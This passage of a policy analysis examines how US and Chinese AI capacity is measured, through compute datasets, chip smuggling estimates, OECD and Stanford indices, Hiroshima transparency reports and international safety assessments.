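It is more useful for checking a single site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, that is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt. The original Colossus, which xAI built with Nvidia chips, got about 670 in early 2025, even though its figure also counts the electricity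 used for cooling. Comparing countries by their data centres' electricity use would therefore make China look stronger than it is.

### Where 75 and 15 percent come from

The most widely quoted national shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which found that about 75 percent of AI supercomputer performance was in the United States and 15 percent in China as of March 2025. The sample consists of the systems that the researchers managed to find, but the UN's scientific panel described it as the world's "top 500" AI supercomputers when it repeated both figures in 2026 (UN News, *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment*).

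They counted a system as an AI supercomputer if its chips were on one campus and it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest system at the time. They ran automated Google searches for phrases like "GPU cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows from 2019 to 2025, then used a language model to extract possible systems from more than 20,000 web pages. Together with existing lists of supercomputers and Epoch AI's model database, this produced 825 entries. After removing probable duplicates, planned systems, doubtful reports and systems that were too small or scattered over several sites, they had 470 left for the national comparison.

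Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. The paper doesn't explain how they searched, because some Chinese websites cited in earlier reports later lost the information or were replaced with malware. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), the public data hide the names of Chinese systems and round their numbers to one significant figure for the same reason. A system with 14,000 chips would appear as 10,000. Epoch AI may show the full data to researchers it trusts, but other readers mostly can't check the Chinese total.

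The ratio also depends on the unit. Pilz and colleagues calculated the shares from 16-bit performance, which gives the United States about five times as much compute as China. Measured in H100-equivalents, the same systems total 850,000 in the United States and 110,000 in China, a ratio of nearly eight. The H100 does 8-bit arithmetic at twice its 16-bit speed, so a chip that can't do 8-bit arithmetic counts for only half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison, and China's systems apparently contain more such chips.

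### What a partial sample does to a national share

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. A small sample can still give the right national shares if it covers every country equally well. If it doesn't, the true ratio is

true US-to-China ratio = observed ratio × (coverage of China ÷ coverage of US)

Suppose the researchers found 20 percent of China's capacity and 10 percent of America's. The true ratio would then be ten to one, and China's share would be about 8 percent. With the coverage figures swapped, the ratio would be two and a half to one and China's share about 25 percent. (Both shares assume 15 percent coverage of other countries.)

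The authors think their shares are reliable because they could check the Chinese total against an outside estimate from IDC, a market research firm. Their dataset covered 10 percent of IDC's total for 2023 and 20 percent for 2024, in line with its coverage of the world as a whole. However, they found no similar total for the United States. The rise in coverage also makes the data less reliable for following trends. Chinese capacity in the dataset grew three and a half times in 2024, while IDC's estimate grew only 1.7 times, so about half of the apparent growth came from better coverage. The dataset also shows China's share rising to 40 percent at the start of 2022, but the authors say they don't know whether that happened.

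A single large system can also change the result. In March 2025, Colossus had slightly more computing power than all the Chinese systems in the dataset combined. Without Colossus, the American share would drop to about 70 percent and China's would rise to about 19 percent.

Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use Epoch AI's cluster data, advise treating the Chinese figures as lower bounds. This is sensible for China's total, but China's share could be too high or too low, because the dataset also misses most American capacity.

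The shares are also getting old. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If the total stock has grown at the same rate, the world now has about five times as much AI compute as it had in March 2025.

### Located, owned, rented and smuggled

A chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a developer in a third. Databases differ in which country they assign it to.

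The newest estimate by location, from October 2026, is by Epoch AI, which used customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where chips end up. It found that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. This method doesn't depend on anyone announcing a data centre, so it should be less sensitive to secrecy than the supercomputer dataset, but it does depend on honest customs records. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

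China's share is smaller when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent. Some of their chips are in data centres abroad, so the 71 percent doesn't measure how much compute is in the United States.

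Smuggling could change China's total a great deal. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI used two methods, which gave 530,000 and 700,000. One started with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted from legal supply chains or missing, and scaled this up by guessing what fraction of smuggling becomes public. The other multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell.

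The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million and may still be too narrow. Two alleged schemes make up about nine-tenths of the evidence of diversion, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. The central guess that a quarter of smuggling is detected draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

China had legally acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, including its own production, out of roughly 22 million worldwide. Adding smuggled chips raises its share from just over 5 percent to about 8 percent, with an interval of 7 to 13 percent.

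| What is counted | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, by location | March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| AI chips, by where they ended up | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| AI chips, by owner, without smuggling | End of 2025 | 71% (five firms only) | just over 5% |
| AI chips, by owner, with smuggling | End of 2025 | no separate estimate | about 8% (7 to 13%) |

Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership figures on 30 April 2026, but the explanatory page for its *AI Chip Owners* data still describes the Chinese total as excluding them. Anyone comparing versions from before and after that date could mistake the change for a jump in Chinese capacity. Two weeks earlier, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, almost as much as China's legal stock.

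None of the figures in the table measure rented compute. A Chinese developer can rent chips from a cloud company in another country, which American rules generally allow. Counts by location assign those chips to the other country, and counts by ownership assign them to the cloud company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a newer project that estimates how much compute the leading developers use, whoever owns it. This would be the most relevant number for judging what Chinese developers can build, but there is no public national total for rented compute.

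### Counting notable models

A simpler way to compare countries is to count their notable models. Pilz and colleagues report that American companies helped develop 338 of the 476 notable models in Epoch AI's database, or 71 percent.

The count of notable models depends on the definition of "notable", which has changed. Epoch AI's older *Epoch Database Guide* accepted a model that improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark, had more than 1,000 citations, was widely used or had historical importance. Epoch AI has since raised the citation threshold to 5,000, although its public *AI Models* page still gives 1,000. Epoch AI now accepts any model that cost more to train than $1 million or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. Staff can also add models they consider equally notable. The definition of a "frontier" model varies too. One page of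 the documentation uses the top five models by training compute at release, and another uses the top ten.

These rules affect countries differently. A cost threshold favours countries whose companies can afford large training runs, while a citation threshold favours older models and those with published papers. The database now marks 1,128 models as notable, more than twice the number in Pilz and colleagues' count, so national totals from different years aren't comparable unless they are recalculated under the same rules.

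Publications also differ in how they count joint work. Counting every model a country "took part in" gives the United States full credit for a model that an American company built with a foreign partner. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* divides such models between countries and adds up training compute instead of counting models. This stops a country from climbing the ranking by releasing many small models, but it makes the result depend on the least certain entries. Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about a hundred times the figure for Qwen3-235B, while a model without a compute figure adds nothing to its country's total.

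### What compute predicts about capability

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute within its borders as China, but most estimates put China's best models only four to eight months behind. The small share of a country's compute needed to train a single model may help explain this. Training Qwen3-235B would take 10,000 H100s about two weeks, and China's legal stock of chips at the end of 2025 was 120 times that size. Compute probably limits how many experiments a country's developers can run, and how many users and AI agents they can serve, more than it limits the quality of their best model. Very large training runs are an exception. If Epoch AI's guess about Grok 4 is right, training it would have taken 100,000 H100s almost five months.

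Training compute is also a poor guide to how individual models rank, as DeepSeek-R1's near-tie with Grok 3 showed. Epoch AI lists the same compute for the April and July 2025 versions of Qwen3-235B, but the July version scored 6 points higher on Epoch's capability index, equal to about five months of progress at the frontier. Some of that gain may have come from extra training that the compute estimate leaves out. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with an estimated eighth of the compute, though the compute estimates for both models are speculative.

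A chip's peak speed can overstate or understate its real performance. Pilz and colleagues point out that Chinese chips may deliver less in training than their specifications suggest, because their software is less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* compared the best chips, Huawei's Ascend 910C and Nvidia's B200, and found only a threefold difference on paper.

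Counting chips in H100-equivalents, the usual unit, can understate China's capacity to run trained models. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export limits, and it has about one-seventh of the H100's raw speed. But it moves data in and out of memory quickly, and on some workloads it runs models about as well as an H100. China imported H20s worth around 220,000 H100-equivalents before the United States restricted them in April 2025. On the workloads that suit them best, those chips could do the work of about 1.5 million H100s, which is more than China's whole legal stock measured in H100-equivalents. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a separate index for running models, which takes memory and communication between chips into account. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times.

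The next two years should provide clearer evidence of how closely capability depends on compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and possibly about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. If capability depends heavily on compute, China's lag in capability should grow, unless imported, smuggled or rented chips make up the shortfall in compute.

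## Official statistics and country rankings

Neither CAISI's figures nor Epoch AI's have official standing in Beijing, because CAISI is part of the US government and Epoch AI is a private research group. One alternative is to use official statistics, as governments already do when they lend and negotiate using numbers such as GDP, whose definitions their statisticians agreed on in advance. For AI, though, much of the data published under official names comes from private sources, and the best-known country rankings depend heavily on weights that a few people chose.

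### What the OECD publishes

The OECD publishes AI policies and statistics by country on its OECD.AI Policy Observatory website. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site has 118 indicators for 60 countries but no overall ranking. The subjects include national AI strategies, research, venture capital, skills, patents and compute. The OECD also runs a scheme under which AI developers report on their own practices.

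The research counts come from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic papers. The OECD counts a paper as AI research if OpenAlex has tagged it with artificial intelligence or machine learning. A paper on computer vision or speech recognition counts only if it also has one of those two tags, so the totals are probably too low. A country that specialises in computer vision may have a larger share of its papers left out than other countries, which could lower its ranking.

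The skills data come from LinkedIn and count the skills members add to their own profiles, according to *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a note for the US Federal Reserve. By this measure, AI skills are 2.6 times as common in the United States as in the world on average. In a country where few people use LinkedIn, the figure describes workers who are not typical of the workforce. The OECD also used a company's data when it compared chatbot use across countries in June 2026, in this case web traffic figures from the analytics company Similarweb.

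Investment figures vary a lot between data series. The OECD's totals for venture capital in AI start-ups from 2012 to 2024, which Haag reproduces, are $598 billion for the United States and $276 billion for China, a ratio of about two to one. Stanford's ratio for private AI investment in 2025 was 23 to one. Timing explains part of the difference, because American private investment in 2025 alone was about 60 percent of the total for the previous twelve years. The definitions also differ. Stanford's total for American private investment from 2013 to 2024 was a little over $470 billion, less than the OECD's figure for venture capital, even though venture capital is only one kind of private investment.

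The ratio also changes with the type of company. In the OECD data, the United States leads China by 13 to one in generative AI start-ups and by only 1.3 to one in start-ups that provide AI compute. Both series leave out Chinese state money. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) cites a footnote in Stanford's report estimating that government-guided funds put $184 billion into AI between 2000 and 2023.

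The OECD produces some estimates itself, including those in a working paper on AI investment by country. In October 2025 it issued a correction that rounded American investment in AI research and development to 90 billion euros (OECD, 2025).

### Counting cloud regions

The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* reported that no country had data on its own AI compute. The OECD and researchers from Oxford then developed a way to collect some of this data from public sources. They counted cloud regions, the areas where companies such as Amazon and Alibaba run data centres and rent computers to the public, and recorded which AI chips each region offered.

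OECD's *The geography of AI compute* reports that a 2023 pilot found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, including 101 in OECD countries. Thirteen OECD countries had rentable chips good enough to train advanced AI systems, and four more had chips that could only run them. The other 21 members had no public cloud compute for AI.

The OECD has since automated the count. It queries each provider's public interface for the chips offered in each availability zone (the smallest location a customer can choose) and sorts the chips into four tiers. Chips in the top tier can train models, those in the second can fine-tune them (adjust a finished model with extra training), those in the third can only run them, and those in the bottom tier are not useful for AI. Each zone gets the tier of its best chip.

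This method shows where chips are available but not how many there are. A zone with a single A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, ranks the same as one with 100,000 of the much newer B200. Counting places can mislead even for ordinary computers. According to figures in Haag's note, the United States has twelve times as many data centres as China but only 1.6 times as many servers.

The count also leaves out government clusters and private ones such as xAI's Colossus, and therefore much of the hardware behind frontier models. Among cloud companies, the OECD covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and the Swiss firm Exoscale, but not yet Oracle, CoreWeave or Huawei.

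These gaps probably affect China most. The OECD's list of the chips it found includes neither Huawei's Ascend chips nor Nvidia's H20. Epoch AI estimates that together these make up more than half of China's legal stock of AI compute. The method is better suited to telling smaller governments whether a local company or university can rent training chips without sending its data abroad.

### The AI Capability Indicators

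The OECD's AI Capability Indicators rate AI as a whole, whoever built it, and do not rank countries. They compare AI with nine human abilities, including vision; manipulation; and knowledge, learning and memory.

The OECD defines five levels for each ability. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and a system at level 5 can replicate every aspect of the human ability. A group of experts rates the most advanced systems of any type, including robots and language models. A system reaches a level only if it performs at that level accurately and consistently, and the experts must link each rating to evidence. The OECD published the scales as a beta version and asked researchers and policymakers for comments.

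So far, the ratings have mainly been used to study jobs. A later OECD paper compares them with what each occupation requires and calculates a "capability gap". A small gap means current AI is close to having the abilities the job needs.

Someone could in principle rate each country's best systems on the same scales. But each scale's five levels cover everything from trivial abilities to fully human ones, so two countries whose best models are four to eight months apart would probably get the same rating on most scales.

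### How a country index works

A composite index adds up statistics that have different units, such as dollars and numbers of papers. To do this, its makers first put each statistic on a scale from 0 to 100:

scaled score = 100 × (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

"Lowest" and "highest" are the extremes among all the countries in the index. The index is then a weighted average of the scaled scores:

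index = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …)

where s is a scaled score and w is its weight. Here is an invented example with two countries, A and B. Other countries set some of the extremes.

| Statistic | Lowest and highest | A | B | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment ($ billion) | 0 and 200 | 200 | 60 | 100 | 30 |
| AI papers (thousands) | 10 and 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
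| New industrial robots (thousands) | 0 and 100 | 40 | 90 | 40 | 90 |

With equal weights, A gets (100 + 60 + 40) ÷ 3 = 66.7 and B gets (30 + 100 + 90) ÷ 3 = 73.3, so B is ahead. If investment counts double, A gets (200 + 60 + 40) ÷ 4 = 75 and B gets (60 + 100 + 90) ÷ 4 = 62.5, so A is well ahead. A overtakes B once investment has about 1.3 times the weight of each of the other two. It would be hard to argue that a weight of 1.2, which puts B first, is clearly better than 1.4, which puts A first.

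The scaling can also lower a country's score when its investment rises. Suppose that A's investment doubles to $400 billion while B's grows by half, to $90 billion. B's investment score falls from 30 to 22.5 because A has raised the top of the scale. B's index score therefore falls, even though B invested more and nothing else about it changed.

### Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is the most prominent index of this kind. It is separate from the model comparison in which Stanford found the performance gap nearly closed. The tool's 2024 edition covered 36 countries with 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars such as research, economy and infrastructure. Stanford averages the indicators within each pillar and then averages the pillars.

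Four senior members of Stanford's team each chose weights from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. Fattorini and colleagues say the team considered education and responsible AI important but gave them low weights because the data covered some countries poorly. When a country has no figure for an indicator, the tool uses the median of the other countries' figures.

The data also suit some countries better than others. All ten economic indicators in the 2024 edition came from three companies: Quid, LinkedIn and Lightcast. The education pillar counted degree programmes taught in English. Two of the four infrastructure indicators came from Top500, a list of supercomputers that relies on owners to report their machines. Haag notes that China stopped reporting around 2023. Most of these choices probably lower China's score. Other indicators, such as the number of AI laws passed or the volume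 of social media discussion, have little to do with capability.

Stanford published its next edition in November 2025, with data up to 2024, as Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, state. The United States scored 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. (A Chinese state institute's index gave the United States almost the same score, 78.44, but gave China 60.49, as 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, reports.)

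In the 2024 edition, which used data for 2023, the scores were 70.06 and 40.17. Stanford changed its method before the next edition, so comparing the two doesn't establish that China fell back in 2024. AI Spectrum India reports that Stanford cut the scored indicators from 42 to 23 and the pillars from eight to seven. The old edition ranked Britain third for 2023, but Outlook Business, using the new edition, says that Britain rose from sixth in 2023 to fifth in 2024. The revision apparently lowered Britain's 2023 rank by three places.

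The tool's data are public, though, and Stanford HAI lets users change the weights with sliders. An American and a Chinese official could each enter their own weights and see where they disagree. That seems more useful for rival governments than the default ranking.

### Other indices

Haag compared four indices, and China's rank ranged from 2nd to 30th:

| Index | What it scores | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
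| Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool | AI activity | 1st | 2nd |
| Global Innovation Index (World Intellectual Property Organization) | Innovation in general | 3rd | 11th |
| Government AI Readiness Index (Oxford Insights) | Readiness to use AI in public services | 1st | 23rd |
| AI Preparedness Index (International Monetary Fund) | Readiness to benefit from AI | 3rd | 30th |

The indices measure different things. For example, the IMF's index scores 174 economies on digital infrastructure, human capital, labour policies, innovation and regulation, according to a summary by NIPFP, an Indian public finance institute. A country could do well on all of these without training a frontier model.

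A country's rank can also give the opposite impression from its score. China's IMF score was 0.64, or 83 percent of the American score of 0.77, yet 28 other countries also scored higher than China. On Stanford's index, China ranked second with less than half the American score.

The OECD's own composite, the OECD.AI Index, assesses how far governments have carried out the five recommendations addressed to them in the OECD AI Principles, a set of guidelines for trustworthy AI. It was published in February 2026 and combines 28 indicators, grouped by recommendation (OECD, 2026). The OECD says that the index is "not intended as a country ranking" and does not measure overall AI readiness. However, another OECD page promotes it as a framework for "measuring national AI capabilities".

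Early on, the OECD planned to cover as many countries as possible, but the published version covers only its members, which leaves out China.

### Whether slow, agreed figures are more useful

The OECD's wider AI partnership includes countries outside the OECD, such as India, Brazil and Singapore. China, already absent from one index, was not among the partnership's 44 members when the OECD relaunched it in 2024. To take part, China would have to accept definitions that other governments had settled.

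Delay is another problem. The November 2025 edition of Stanford's tool stops at the end of 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. The estimated gap between the best American and Chinese models is shorter than the time it takes to publish an annual statistic. Delays also cause confusion about dates. Haag's October 2025 table labels Stanford's scores as 2025 data, although Stanford calculated them from 2023 data.

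National statistics also mostly measure how widely a country uses AI. In the official surveys that Haag collected, 19.8 percent of German firms used AI, compared with 9.4 percent of American firms, even though American companies develop most of the leading models. China had no comparable official figure.

A defender of official statistics could reply that they are slow because governments need time to agree on definitions, and that governments can't argue from the same number without them. The adoption surveys support this. A survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG put AI use at 53 percent in the United States and 89 percent in China. The US figure is more than five times the official one, largely because the two differ in who was surveyed and what counted as use. Faster data would not resolve that difference.

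China has also accepted OECD work before. In June 2019, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles based on the OECD AI Principles. But those are broad statements of values, and a government gives up less by endorsing them than by accepting a statistic that shows it behind other countries.

The record on measurement is weaker. Even allies have not settled on one definition of AI use. The US Census Bureau asks firms about the past two weeks, while Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reports use over a year. A slow process also does not guarantee a stable series. The OECD's expert group met eight times in two years to develop its index, but the OECD still warns readers to be careful with year-to-year changes because the indicators and data may change.

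The reply therefore works for things that change slowly, such as electricity supply or the share of firms using AI, where last year's figure is still roughly right, but it works badly for the frontier. However, even if people take a long time to agree on a definition, the figures that use it can arrive quickly. The OECD's cloud count already does this in a small way, since experts helped settle the chip tiers and software now collects the data. A similar arrangement for model tests or chip stocks would need Chinese statisticians to help write the definitions and Chinese companies to supply the data.

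## What developers report under the Hiroshima code of conduct

Some AI companies already report to the OECD every year on how they manage risk, under the Hiroshima code of conduct that the G7 group of large democracies adopted in 2023. The reports don't cover how capable the companies' models are, and no Chinese developer has filed one. They are still relevant here because rivals might find it easier to share facts about safety practice than about who leads.

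### From the code to the questionnaire

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces the code to the G7's May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, where leaders were responding to the rapid spread of generative AI. That December, G7 ministers adopted a voluntary code of 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. These include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, marking AI-generated content and helping to develop technical standards.

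In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies followed the code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it that summer with 20 organisations from ten countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The OECD launched the finished version on 7 February 2025.

That version had 39 questions in seven sections: risk evaluation, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incidents, marking of AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. For example, companies had to say how they classify risks, whether outside experts help assess them and whether they have a programme to detect insider threats. Companies were not asked for test scores, compute figures or numbers of chips. The closest question was whether they publish documents on their models' capabilities and limitations.

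### Who can file and who checks

Each organisation attests that its answers are accurate, and the OECD publishes them in full on its website. Under the first version's rules, OECD staff checked that the organisation was in an eligible country, had answered every question and had supplied working links, but not whether the answers were true. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list if it acts against its own report, but someone other than the staff would probably have to discover the problem.

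An organisation can file only if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or its wider AI partnership, or has signed up to the OECD AI Principles. China belongs to neither group and, according to Agence Europe, was not among the 42 countries that signed the principles in May 2019. Its endorsement of the G20's version doesn't count, so Chinese companies can't file unless China has signed since. Bogen and colleagues point out that the rules also exclude companies from up to 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates.

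### Sixty reports

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, and six more followed that year. By 30 November 2026 the OECD listed 60:

| Country | Filed in 2025 | Filed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark, Israel, Luxembourg | 2 | 1 |
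| Total | 25 | 35 |

These reports come from about 44 organisations, many of which filed in both years. Few of them build frontier models. The list includes a South Korean preparatory school and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have filed, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have not. France's Mistral AI was among more than 50 organisations that pledged in May 2026 to file, but it had not done so by the end of November.

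The number of reports from a country therefore does not indicate its capability. Japan would rank first by that measure, and France's sudden rise probably reflects its 2026 G7 presidency.

### What the 2025 analysis found

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses 20 reports from the first round, though later OECD pages put the number at 25. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the results. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards when a model reaches them. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few used technical marks such as watermarks. Several said that writing the report had improved communication between their engineers, lawyers and executives.

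The companies' accounts are self-reported and hard to compare. In the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues reviewed, 13 organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Most did not clearly distinguish current practices from planned ones. They described red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Some of the companies best able to provide detail gave less of it and referred readers to their own publications. The Brookings Institution, which co-published the review, receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so it had no obvious reason to judge the reports harshly.

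The companies objected strongly to ranking the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty. They have a point, because a company that admits a weakness might rank below one that keeps quiet. But if nobody compares the reports, a careful company gains little from filing a good one.

### The 2026 revision

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026 and demonstrated it on 2 June (OECD, 2026). It combines tick-boxes with written answers, separates companies that build models from those that use them, and covers AI agents. The OECD asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis. It received 31 reports between June and September and has since given 15 January 2027 as the cut-off, according to *Inside AI risk management*.

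The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports early results from the new format. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Of those, 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks, and eight assess the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. Simple counts of safety practices like these were not easy to produce from the first version. However, they give a firm with fewer than ten employees the same weight as OpenAI, so they are of little use for judging the frontier.

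### Inside two laboratories' reports

OpenAI's 30-page *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) would show a Chinese official that OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches "High" and before it further develops one that reaches "Critical". It tests whether models could help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks and how well they can act autonomously. The American and British AI safety institutes and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo, have also tested OpenAI's models.

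The official would also learn that more than 100 outside testers had access to early versions of GPT-4o for several months before its launch. OpenAI therefore had a working version months before the public did, which is about as close as the report's section on risk evaluation comes to revealing a lead. But the report came out almost a year after GPT-4o, too late for the information to be of much use.

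The same section does not give any model's test scores or the level it had reached. For results, it refers readers to system cards, the technical documents that OpenAI publishes with its models, which the official could have read without the OECD's help.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is ten pages long and contains no performance figures. It answers most questions by naming a section of Anthropic's Transparency Hub website. Anthropic can update that site at any time, so a reader in 2026 may not find the material the report cited in April 2025.

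A report can also describe good practice while the company falls short of it. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (9 April 2025) reported that Google had released its new model without a model card, the usual document on a model's testing. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, said that such failures were especially disappointing from companies that had pledged to follow the Hiroshima code. Nine days later, the OECD published Google's 28-page report under that code. The OECD checked eligibility, completeness and links, so a missing model card would not have delayed publication.

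### Disclosure rules with more force

Other disclosure rules put more pressure on developers, but they don't always tell the public more.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and developers of general-purpose models can use an official code of practice to show that they comply. METR (2025) wrote a template for a company safety framework based on that code, with sections on reports for individual models and on independent external assessors. The Hiroshima questionnaire asks about outside assessment but doesn't require it. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, found that 80 percent of the questions in version 2.0 of the questionnaire concern matters that the EU rules also cover, according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. Of those questions, 58 percent align strongly or partly with the EU requirements, which is a little under half of the questionnaire. The Hiroshima reports are all public,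 but much of what developers prepare under the EU rules goes to the regulator, so foreign governments cannot use it.

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for the state to also require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, which would extend the law to models not yet released.

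In China, companies must file public generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and pass a security assessment. The regulator publishes lists of services that have completed the process, but not the assessments. The lists show which Chinese products are on the market, but little about how safe or capable they are.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, but it could provide the outside check that the Hiroshima process lacks. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. If the auditors' findings stay private, they may reassure the US government but give the Chinese government no information.

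The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading Western developers had published fuller safety frameworks as American and EU deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a stricter system, in which frontier developers would test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency with power to act.

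### Whether safety practice is a better subject

Reporting a lag in months always puts one country behind the other. But both countries could truthfully say that outsiders test their best models before release, and neither would lose face or learn who leads. Sheehan's case for some mutual awareness also relies on this kind of information.

Some evidence suggests that safety practice and capability are separate enough for this to work. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, graded eight developers. Anthropic came first with 2.67 points, followed by OpenAI with 2.31 and Google DeepMind with 2.08. The other five were close together, with xAI at 1.17, China's Z.ai at 1.12, Meta at 1.10, DeepSeek at 1.02 and Alibaba Cloud at 0.98. Meta and xAI received grades similar to Z.ai's, although they have far more computing power.

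But grades can also be used to rank countries. The five American companies average 1.87 points and the three Chinese ones 1.04, and the Chinese government would have little reason to accept that comparison from an American organisation. A plain list of practices would be easier to accept, because nobody would have to agree on how much each practice should count.

Detailed safety reports can also reveal how capable a model is. If OpenAI announced that a new model had reached "High" in cybersecurity, a rival would learn roughly what it could have learned from a hacking benchmark. Google says in its Hiroshima report that it may use outside evaluators to judge how close a model is to its "critical capability levels", and publishing their judgment would reveal similar information. Companies could avoid most of this disclosure by reporting procedures and leaving out results. They could say whether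 outsiders tested the model, for how long, and who had the authority to stop the launch. Even then, the length of the testing period would show roughly how long the company had the model before anyone else saw it.

A government that learns that its rival spends three months testing each model might copy the practice, or it might see a chance to get three months ahead by testing less. A country can test its models carefully whether it is a year ahead or a year behind, so officials who want to know the gap would still need benchmarks and chip counts, though facts about safety practice could make those figures less alarming.

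The Hiroshima reports are not yet good enough even for this narrower purpose, since they are vague, unchecked and include no Chinese developer. Chinese developers may be absent more because of the venue than the subject. Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese government research institute and a University of Cambridge researcher all contributed to the Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*.

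## International scientific assessments and where they place nations

China is absent from the Hiroshima process but takes part in both of the main international scientific assessments of AI, the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's scientific panel on AI. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition of the report and voted against appointing the panel's members. Both assessments compare countries in only a few places, using figures that come mostly from Epoch AI and Stanford.

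### How the Safety Report works

At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the attending governments asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. The British government commissioned the work, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

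Bengio leads a team of more than 30 writers. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior advisers, to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations. In *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), Australia's Department of Industry names Liming Zhu, a research director at the country's national science agency, as its nominee.

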